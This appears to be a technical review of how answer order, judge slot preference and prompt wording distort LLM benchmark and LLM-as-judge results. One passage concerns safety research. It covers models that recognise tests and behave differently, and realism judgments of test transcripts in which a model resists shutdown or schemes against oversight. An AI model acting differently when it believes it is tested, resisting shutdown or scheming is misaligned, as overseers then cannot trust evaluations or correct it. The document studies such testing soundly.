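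The rotations also reveal the preference without an answer key. The answers that the model knows land once on each letter, and the others all land on C, so C receives 55% of all answers and every other letter receives 15%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* measures this unevenness as the standard deviation of the letters' shares, $f$, and proves that it is a product:

$$\text{std}(f) = \text{FL} \times \text{std}(g)$$

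Here FL is the flip rate for the chosen option across the rotations, and $g$ gives the letters' shares among the answers to the questions that flipped. In the example, the score is 0.4 × 0.433 = 0.173. A model that changed its choice on 80% of questions, but chose C in only 62.5% of the answers to those questions, would also get 0.173. A single bias score would not show that the second model is much less stable.

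### The leaderboard that changed order

In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues put every right answer in MMLU in the same slot, first at A, then at B, C and D, and ranked 11 open models each time. With the answers at B, Llama2-7b-chat rose from tenth to second. The paper reports this eight-place move as the maximum, but its results include a larger one. Llama2-7b, which normally came last with 41.8%, came first with 66.4% when the answers were at A, narrowly ahead of Yi-34b, the usual leader. With the answers at D, it scored 23.4%, slightly worse than guessing.

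Averaging each model's four scores almost restores the original ranking. Every average is within 3 points of the model's normal score, and only two adjacent models, Mistral-7b and Llama2-70b-chat, swap places. The right answers in the normal test are spread over the four slots, so most of the effect of slot preference had already averaged out. The large jumps show that the preferences were strong, but they overstate how much those preferences affected an ordinary MMLU ranking.

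Random shuffling is a more realistic change. In the three subjects that Alzahrani and colleagues had checked by hand, shuffling lowered Yi-6b's score by 8.3 points, moving it from third to ninth, and moved Llama2-13b-chat from ninth to fifth. These subjects have only about 300 questions in total. If a shuffle changed whether a model was right on a quarter of them, with gains and losses equally likely, the model's score would typically move by about 3 points. Several of the reported changes are no larger than that, but Yi-6b's loss is.

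The researchers also gave all five worked examples the same answer letter and reported that scores fell by 12 to 28 points. These drops are hard to interpret because the normal scores appear to cover all of MMLU, while those with the altered examples cover only three subjects.

### Nonsense questions and unlabelled options

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, used questions that no model could answer from knowledge to test the effect of the examples. Their dataset, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 questions. Each question is a string of five to twenty random words with four options of one to six random words each, and one option is randomly chosen as the correct answer.

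Nowak and colleagues gave these questions to 13 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, after five worked examples. They put the right answer in the same slot in every example and test question, and repeated this for each of the four slots. A model that always favoured one slot would score 100% once and 0% three times, for an average of 25%, so a higher average has to come from the examples.

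Under the standard format, with lettered options and a letter as the answer, the models' average scores ranged from 40% to 95%, with a mean of 67%. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, scored highest and referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 67% without mentioning them. According to an appendix, all models scored about 25% when the answers kept their original random places, as they should if the examples were their only clue. But the results table gives 34% to 99% for that run, so those figures may come from one of the runs with moved answers and be mislabelled.

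The proposed remedy is to replace the option letters with identical dashes and have the model repeat the full text of its choice. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then matches the reply to the closest option. This reduced the mean NonsenseQA score from 67% to 35%, though gpt-oss-20b still scored 54%. Asking for the full text reduced scores more than removing the letters did, and doing both reduced them the most.

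Nowak and colleagues also applied the new format to five ordinary benchmarks. The variance of a model's accuracy across answer positions fell to about a third of its previous value (geometric mean over models and benchmarks), so the standard deviation fell by a little over 40%. Variance fell to 11% of its previous value on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but only to 99% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

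Mean accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.6 points, depending on the benchmark. The largest drop was on CommonsenseQA, where the models seem to have gained the lost points by copying. In the original order, the 13 models averaged 73.5% with letters and 74.0% with dashes and full-text answers. With letters, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 64% in the original order and averaged 89% when the examples and the test questions shared an answer letter. With dashes and full-text answers, the two figures were 73% and 74%.

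The new format left a large position effect on MMLU-Pro. With letters, Phi-4 scored 58% in the published order and averaged 42% when the correct answer was moved. With dashes and full-text answers, the corresponding figures were 53% and 38%. Memorisation could cause this drop, but so could sensitivity to answer position, which the researchers acknowledge their format does not correct.

### Newer models

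In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the moved-answer test on MMLU with newer models. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst slot. "Step by step" means the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. The models' separate thinking modes were off.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
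|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Reasoning before answering reduced the gap in most cases. Li and colleagues also credit model size, but larger models did not always have smaller gaps. For direct answers without examples, DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, at 6.6 points. The examples could widen the gap, as they did for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap also varied with language. When GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step without examples, its gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese.

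There is less evidence for reasoning models, which generate long chains of thought before they answer. Li and colleagues call them nearly immune to position bias, but the only ones they tested were DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode. Thinking reduced the bias in V3.2, while V4 had little bias even without it.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,037 practice questions for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and found no systematic change in accuracy when the options were shuffled. Results changed on 0.5–6.2% of the questions for frontier models and 25–30% for small models. The study attributes the small models' changes to chance because gains and losses were about equal. A preference for certain option positions would also produce equal gains and losses if the right answers were evenly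 spread across positions. The even spread of the models' answers across the letters is better evidence against a strong preference.

High accuracy can also hide a preference. Every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer across the rotations, so with $K$ options and average accuracy $A$, the flip rate can't exceed $K(1 - A)$. At 95% accuracy on four-option questions, at most 20% can flip. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study of four commercial models by Tamba (2026), in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A model that shows no bias on an easy benchmark may therefore still show it on a harder one.

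Questions without a right answer avoid this ceiling. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose among five randomly ordered responses to each escalation scenario. It picked the first one in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, where a model unaffected by order would average 20%. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference in so large a sample, but the preference is weak. None of these studies includes the flagship models of autumn 2026.

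### What the remedies cost and leave uncorrected

The remedies differ in how many times the model must answer each question and in which problems they leave.

| Remedy | Answers needed per four-option question | Main problems that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One random order, right answers evenly spread | 1 | Individual answers depend on the order |
| Rotation | 4 | Lucky guesses, effects of neighbouring options |
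| Full permutation | 24 | Lucky guesses, clues in the options |
| Unlabelled options, full-text answer | 1, plus matching | Slot preference, some copying of examples |
| Free-text answer, no options shown | 1, plus grading | Grading errors, questions that need their options |

Rotation puts every option in every position, but mostly keeps the same options next to one another. Full permutation uses every possible order, so it also varies which options are adjacent. *Hearing the Order* (2025) found that it improved on rotation for models that answer questions about audio. But the number of permutations grows quickly with the number of options, and a ten-option question has 3,628,800 permutations compared with ten rotations.

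Evaluators who can read a model's probabilities can correct for its letter preference with less computation. They can estimate the preference on 5% of the questions and divide it out of the model's probabilities on the rest. They can also ask each question in one order and its reverse, then multiply each option's two probabilities. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* compared these methods on 41 open models. The average score gap between the best and worst letter for the right answer was 16.7 points without correction, 9.6 after dividing out the preference and 8.2 after combining the two orders.

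However, dividing out the preference hardly changed the flip rate, and the share of model pairs that changed rank between rotations stayed at 15.4%. Combining the orders lowered that share to 10.6% and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also added 6.2 points to the share of questions on which a model consistently chose the same wrong option.

A majority vote over several orders has a similar drawback as a measurement, because it can make the answers more accurate as well as more stable. *PageRecall* used a majority vote over three orders, which changed four of 50 answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. A score from voting is therefore not comparable with another model's score from a single run.

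In a timing test by Nowak and colleagues, their unlabelled-option format added only about 3% to the total running time. It doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, and evaluators can average out the remaining slot preference by also rotating the options.

Reordering the options doesn't help when their text gives away the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the questions in a legal benchmark and showed models only the options. Averaging over all four positions of the right answer changed the models' scores by no more than 2.2 points, so the clues were in the text of the options. Asking for a free-text answer without showing any options removes these clues, along with the positions and labels. But a question such as "Which of the following is the smallest?" can't be answered without its options, and someone still has to decide whether a differently worded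 answer is correct.

One option order can be enough for an average score. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) ran a social-bias test with all three rotations of the answer options, one of which was "unknown". A single fixed rotation misstated the model's rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points, but 7.8% of the items switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when the order changed. An evaluator who needs a dependable result for each item would therefore need to run all the rotations.

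## Order of two answers shown to a judge

To compare two models on open-ended tasks such as essays and chat replies, evaluators often show a judge the question with one answer from each model and ask which answer is better. In this method, called pairwise judging, one answer has to come first. Developers use the verdicts to rank and train models, so a judge that favours one position can distort both the rankings and the training.

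### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge compares the same two answers twice, with their slots swapped the second time. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins both times. In the other pairs, ignoring ties, the same slot wins both times. If that slot is usually the first, the judge has a first-slot preference.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from models A and B in both orders.

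| Outcome | Pairs | Winner when A is first | Winner when A is second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins both times | 40 | A | A |
| B wins both times | 25 | B | B |
| First slot wins both times | 30 | A | B |
| Second slot wins both times | 5 | B | A |

Position consistency is 40 + 25 = 65%. If A always came first, it would win 40 + 30 = 70% of the comparisons. If A always came second, it would win 40 + 5 = 45%, and the evaluator would conclude that B was the better model. A's average win rate over both orders is 57.5%.

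The judge picks the first answer in 70 comparisons when A is first and in 55 when B is first, which is 62.5% of all comparisons. Some studies report the distance between this share and 50%, here 12.5 points, as the judge's position bias. This number is half the difference between the 30 pairs where the judge picked the first answer in both orders and the 5 where it picked the second answer in both orders. It can be zero even if the order decides many verdicts, because the two kinds of pairs can cancel out. Flips in both directions can leave accuracy unchanged for the same reason.

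### Judges differ in which slot they favour

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran the swap test on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Three judges, run at temperature zero, read an article with two summaries and replied with one letter for the first summary, the second, or a tie. The table includes only the pairs in which the verdict depended on the order.

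| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The "other" pairs are presumably those with a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned almost entirely towards the second summary. If the table covers the same 1,000 SummEval comparisons as another analysis in the paper, the order affected about nine in ten of Haiku's verdicts.

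The researchers' estimates of each judge's position preference imply that, if forced to choose between two equally good summaries, Haiku would pick the second about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55%. DeepSeek's result is compatible with no preference for either position.

Haiku looked far less biased in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of chat replies from the MT-Bench benchmark. Haiku's position bias was only 4.1 points out of a possible 50. The two studies used different texts and prompts. *BayesJudge* allowed judges to answer only with a single letter, while Norman and colleagues also collected free-form reasoning. Either difference might explain the gap, so evaluators can't assume that a judge's slot preference on one task will carry over to another.

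GPT-4o-mini's position preference seems to change direction between studies. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that it favours the first slot. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task and in random order. With GPT-4o-mini, answer A won the majority on 21 tasks, or 72% (p = 0.024). With GPT-4.1-mini, A won the majority on 17, which is well within chance.

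But the A answers all came from GPT-4o-mini and the B answers from GPT-4o, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own writing. The study's other numbers also make a slot preference doubtful. If "A" meant the first slot and the order was random, a judge that firmly preferred one answer would say "A" in about half of the repeats. On the median task, however, only 4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from the majority. So either "A" stood for a particular answer or the order hardly varied, and in both cases the 72% can't be separated from a preference for the answers themselves.

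The study is more informative about random variation. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same task. At temperature zero, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Repeating a test does not reveal the preference

Checking that a judge's verdicts are repeatable does not detect position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run. Norman and colleagues found less extreme cases of this when they ran 16 of their 21 judges three to five times at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, but it also had the largest position bias of all 21 judges, at 19.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

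The exact sizes of these biases are less certain. Norman and colleagues report the distance from 50% without its direction, so their figures don't show which slot each judge favoured. Some of the figures also conflict with the flip rates in the same paper. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had a position bias of 5.7 points. Without ties, this means that the order must decide at least 11.4% of pairs, but the model's verdict changed after a swap in only 7.7%. Ties or differences between the two sets of runs must have affected at least one of these numbers, and the same could be true for Qwen and Gemini.

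### Close answers

The order of two answers matters most when they are similar in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* using SAGE, a test of judges that needs no human labels. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 judges compare all 15 possible pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed about which answer was better, including cases where it called a tie in only one order.

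| Judge | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human judges | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The inconsistency rate rose for all 13 judges. The human inconsistency rates come from 20 graduate students and only 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so they include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order.

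A simple model explains the increase. Suppose the first slot adds 0.5 to the log-odds that an answer wins. If two answers are equally good, each wins 62% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, a difference of 24 points. If one answer is much better, and its quality adds 3 to the log-odds, it wins 97% of the time in the first slot and 92% in the second, a difference of 5 points.

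However, chance also flips close verdicts most easily. Feng and colleagues ran the judges at their default temperatures, so their rates reflect both slot preference and chance. In ten reruns with two Qwen models, the overall rate hardly changed, but it is an average over 9,750 pairs and would stay steady even if many individual verdicts were random. To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to repeat each order several times.

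Whether two answers count as close also depends on the judge. Norman and colleagues compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The median flip rate after a swap rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but the rate fell by about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably because a judge that can solve the problem can tell which answer is right, while both answers look plausible to a weaker judge.

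### Order effects with a single answer

Scoring each answer separately avoids the order of answers in a pair, but the score descriptions in the prompt still have an order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models that scored one text at a time on a five-point scale. The prompt described each score, and the researchers listed the five descriptions in ten orders so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored the order would choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

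On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the first description in the list 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time. All the judges had the same prompts, so the layout can't fully explain the direction of the bias. *BayesJudge* attributes position bias to how models are trained and how they process text, but none of these studies tests why one model favors earlier positions and another favors later ones.

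When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, such as the coherence and fluency of a summary, their order may also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the list of criteria and found that a criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, a criterion's average score on a five-point scale was 0.80 points higher in its highest-scoring position than in its lowest-scoring one.

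The order of the score descriptions can also change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers per prompt by their average scores over the ten orders, then again by their average scores over ten runs in the usual order. The top candidate differed for 15–41% of the prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may come from ties. At temperature zero, a candidate gets nearly the same whole-number score in all ten runs of the same order, so several candidates can tie for first place. Averaging over different orders produces fractional scores that separate them. This could explain why even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no slot preference, changed its top candidate on 21–38% of prompts.

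### A distorted measure of realism

Slot preference can also affect safety research. A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use, so researchers want their test scenarios to look realistic. One measure is the realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge considers a test transcript more realistic than one from real use.

Menon checked this measure with ten test transcripts, five about a model resisting shutdown and five about a model scheming against oversight. Two judges compared each one with ten real conversations in both orders, three times per order, which gave 300 comparisons per scenario. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the test transcripts won 30 to 43 percentage points more often when they came second. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet described one transcript as a "carefully constructed evaluation" when it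 came first and as genuine research when it came second.

Averaging the two orders did not give a consistent measure of how realistic the transcripts were. The averaged win rates were 28–45% with Sonnet and 4.4–7% with Opus. When the judges instead rated each transcript alone from 0 to 10, no test transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, which corresponds to a win rate of 0%.

Slot preference can produce part of this discrepancy even after averaging across the two slots. If a test transcript never won in the first slot but won 43% of the time in the second, its average win rate would be 21.5%. Sonnet's rates were higher than this, so showing transcripts in pairs must also have affected its verdicts in some other way. For Opus, half the difference between the slots is 3.5 to 4.5 points, which could account for most of its win rate. The study used only five test transcripts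 per scenario, and Menon leaves open whether single ratings or pairs better reflect the kind of test recognition that matters for safety.

### Averaging, ties and an order term

Evaluators can deal with slot preference in three main ways. Applied to the 100 pairs in the earlier example, they give these results:

| Remedy | Result | Effect on small real differences |
|---|---|---|
| Swap and average | A wins 57.5% | Shrinks them towards zero |
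| Count disagreement as a tie | 40 wins for A, 25 for B, 35 ties | Turns many of them into ties |
| Model the order | A would win 58.0% without a slot effect | Keeps their size, but may need many more comparisons |

Averaging over both orders gives neither model an advantage from its slot. But when the order decides a pair, each model gets one win, which pulls the average towards 50%. The stronger the judge's slot preference, the larger this effect. Suppose A's answers are slightly better than B's, so that a judge without a slot preference would choose them 57.4% of the time. If the slot changes the log-odds by 0.5, A's average win rate is 57.0%. If the slot changes the log-odds by 4.7, as *BayesJudge* estimates for Haiku on news summaries, A's average win rate is 50.3%, a lead too small for an ordinary evaluation to detect.

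Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judgments as judging every pair twice and also removes the slot's advantage on average. The slot still affects each verdict, so the result is noisier. Xu and colleagues found that random orders of the score descriptions worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Averaging over ten balanced orders improved agreement with human scores. Averaging over three achieved 70% of that improvement, while running the same order ten times achieved only 8%.

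Counting disagreements as ties leaves A's lead in the example at 15 points, as averaging does, but also shows that 35 verdicts depended on the order. If the evaluator drops these ties, A's win rate rises to 40 out of 65, or 62%, because the judge found a clear difference in most of the remaining pairs. A pair with a small real difference is likely to end up among the ties, so such a tie shows only that the verdict changed with the order, not that the answers are equally good.

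The judge should also be able to declare a tie in each comparison. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that an evaluator can't recover the number of ties from forced choices. For example, if a judge chooses A in 60% of forced choices, it might prefer A in 60% of pairs and B in 40%. It might also prefer A in 48% and B in 32%, consider the two answers equal in the other 20%, and choose A in 60% of those ties.

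The remaining option is to estimate the slot's effect and remove it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results, gives each competitor $i$ a score $s_i$. The log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are the difference between their scores. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term for the order:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_i - s_j + ab$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers $i$, and $a$ is 1 if $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. The number $b$ is the judge's slot preference, which is positive if the judge favors the first slot and negative if it favors the second.

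In the example, A wins 70% of the time in the first slot and 45% in the second, which correspond to log-odds of 0.847 and −0.201. Half their sum, 0.323, is the difference in quality, and half their difference, 0.524, is the slot effect $b$. Without the slot effect, A would win 58.0% of the time, which is close to the simple average of 57.5% because the slot preference is moderate.

With a stronger preference, averaging can also distort the distances between several models. Suppose $b$ is 2, model A leads B by 1, and B leads C by 1. In log-odds, the averaged win rates give A a lead of 0.45 over B and B a lead of 0.45 over C, but they give A a lead of 1.05 over C, which is more than the sum of 0.90. No single set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three results.

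An evaluator can't estimate $b$, the effect of being shown first, if the only comparison always shows A before B, because the judge's preference could come from either quality or position. But the evaluator doesn't need to show every pair in both orders. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the quality differences cancel when the three log-odds of the first answer winning are added, leaving $3b$.

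Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders on three sets of human preferences. To simulate a badly designed evaluation, they then took five order-sensitive judges and kept 95% of the pairs in the same order. Rankings that ignored order became worse at predicting human choices, while those with an order term stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

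The formula assumes that a judge's slot preference is the same for all pairs, but Haiku's results suggest that it can vary greatly between tasks. The formula also does not handle ties, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work. If a judge's slot preference is very strong, its verdicts contain little information about quality. With the slot preference that *BayesJudge* estimates for Haiku, an evaluator would need about 28 times as many comparisons to measure a small difference as precisely as with an unbiased judge.

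A judge that is less sensitive to order in the first place would be better. Feng and colleagues had judges write a scoring guide once for each question and then use it for every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. Combining three strong judges barely helped on the hard version of SAGE, where the inconsistency rate was 24.5%, compared with 25.0% for the best single judge. Xu and colleagues studied the order of score descriptions and found that telling the judge to ignore it had almost no effect, while adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the judge's preference for particular slots by about a third.

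## Wording and format of the prompt

An evaluator also has to choose the words around the questions and options. One prompt template might begin with "Select the correct answer", label the options A to D and ask for a single letter. Another might begin with "Which response fits best?", number the options and ask for a full sentence. Whether a model should score the same under both depends on which aspects of the task the change preserves.

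### What each kind of change preserves

| Change | Example | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Options labelled 1 to 4 instead of A to D | Yes, though its form may change |
| Paraphrase | "Is this accurate?" instead of "Is this factually correct?" | Yes, if both ask for the same thing |
| Reversal | "Is this non-toxic?" instead of "Is this toxic?" | No, a yes should become a no |
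| New story | A bluffing game presented as a list of payoffs | Only if the story carries no relevant information |

Changing a prompt's layout does not change the question, so it should not affect whether the model answers correctly. But a format can also restrict how the model works. A template that leaves room for reasoning makes the task easier than one that allows only a single letter.

Paraphrased questions rarely mean exactly the same thing. For example, the answers to "Is this summary coherent?" and "Is this summary easy to follow?" might differ for a summary made of simple sentences in a jumbled order. A reversed question must be the exact opposite of the original. "Was this reply harmful?" isn't the opposite of "Was this reply helpful?", because a reply can be neither.

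Putting the same problem in a new story needs the most care. A person might bluff freely in a card game but not in a salary negotiation with the same payoffs, because the two settings carry different expectations about honesty. A model that does the same isn't necessarily unreliable. A new story may also change the model's behaviour by making the prompt look more like a test. If the problem has a fixed answer, such as the product of two numbers, the story should make no difference.

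### Differences between templates, or between scoring methods

Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change accuracy by up to 76 points on some benchmarks, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of models (both described in Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, *JudgeSense*, 2026). Many researchers concluded that language models are very sensitive to wording.

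Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored most of the benchmarks in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers. In the alternative method, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the model's written reply matched the correct answer.

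On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, Gemma-2, a small open model, scored between 25% and 90% with the conventional method, depending on the template. Guessing would give about 25%. With the judge, Gemma-2 averaged 90%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but the correct figure is probably 1.7, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.

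Some of the templates suggest how the conventional method could go wrong. One asked the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will probably begin with "I", so the probabilities it gives to the bare letters may not reliably show which option it would choose.

The judge also made the rankings of the four open models more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same ranking every time. With four models, swapping two that are next to each other in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

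| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A judge isn't always necessary. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional program already recognised different ways of writing the same expression. It gave a correlation of 0.96 across all seven models, the same as the judge.

The results for GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, support the argument less well. Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 with the judge, but that figure includes three commercial models that the conventional method did not score. Among the four open models, the ranking still varied considerably, perhaps because their scores were close together. Benchmarking libraries can have different default templates, so two laboratories might rank such models differently even if neither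 picked a template to favour one of them.

Three students checked the judge by marking one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions overall and 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. The result therefore changed at least once on nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions, though Hua and colleagues see the findings as evidence that templates matter little.

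However, a question counts as changed if even one of the twelve templates produces a different result from the rest, although only 11 of the 66 possible pairs of templates then disagree. The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For right-or-wrong results, two random templates can disagree on at most $(1-\kappa)/2$ of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, $\kappa$ was 0.67, which gives a maximum of 16%. Better scoring removes most of the change in the average on some benchmarks, but individual results can still depend on the template.

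### How much sensitivity the judge adds

Using a judge adds another prompt whose wording might affect the scores. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, but they do not report rewording the judge's instructions.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran such a test with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge received each item under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words, and then received both prompts again unchanged. The repeats show how often a judge's decision changes when the prompt stays the same. The drop in agreement due to rewording is the agreement between identical prompts minus the agreement between the two wordings.

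| Task | The judge's decision | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rate a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factuality | Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Preference | Choose the better of two replies | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Judges from the same developer may share the same weaknesses, so 25 judges are not 25 independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a loss of more than 2 points, their threshold, only for coherence and factuality. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

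The five-point scale explains much of the loss for coherence, because more possible ratings give a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Many of the rating changes were also only one point.

Subtracting the disagreement between repeats prevents random variation from counting as sensitivity to wording, but it also makes noisy judges look more stable than they are. Suppose a judge answers yes to an item with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. The expected cost of rewording is then

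$$(p-q)^2$$

A judge loses 100 points of agreement if it switches from always answering yes to always answering no, but only 9 points if its rate of yes answers falls by 30 points, from 80% to 50%.

When rating coherence, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time it saw an identical prompt, but only 66.8% of the time after rewording. In one set of runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same rating 63.0% of the time on identical prompts and 62.8% after rewording. It was too inconsistent for the test to detect much effect from rewording, so the drop of only 0.2 percentage points is not evidence of stability. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from their averages any result with less than 90% agreement on identical prompts.

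The same judge can also look more stable when it is working less reliably. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and through an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time. Rewording the prompt lowered agreement on coherence by 20.6 points in the direct runs and by 12.4 points with the agent program, but the drop was smaller only because agreement on identical prompts had already fallen from 99.8% to 68.4%. Batching may have contributed to that fall, but so may temperature, which the researchers could not control in the agent program.

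The study did not include any OpenAI models as judges. No one independently checked that the instructions in each of the 40 pairs called for the same judgment, so real differences in meaning may account for part of the measured effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Yagubyan, in which switching between equivalent templates changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases for two judges from one provider.

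These results don't contradict the argument of Hua and colleagues, because the judges had different tasks. Theirs only had to compare a reply with a correct answer given in the prompt. For questions with short, definite answers, replacing rigid matching with such a judge probably removes much more sensitivity to wording than it adds. When a judge rates an essay from 1 to 5, it usually isn't replacing rigid matching, and its own sensitivity to wording directly affects the score.

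### Asking the opposite question

In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, one factuality template reversed the question by mistake. This swapped the meanings of the two answers, so judges that understood both wordings appeared to contradict themselves. That version also put the correct answer first in every pair. The researchers withdrew it and rebuilt the benchmark.

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges opposite versions of the same questions. They asked whether an answer was truthful or not truthful, whether a text was toxic or non-toxic, and whether a sentence was grammatically correct or incorrect. They also asked whether a reply to a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's safety rules, had provided or avoided practical help with a prohibited goal. The table shows how often five of the judges contradicted themselves by giving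 the same answer to both versions.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% |

A judge that guessed at random would contradict itself half the time, and one that always answered yes would do so every time. Rates far above 50% therefore suggest that a judge tends to give the same answer whatever the question. Random variation explains little of GPT-5-mini's result, since its answers differed in only 0.8% of cases when the researchers ran identical prompts three times. They did not run this check for the other judges.

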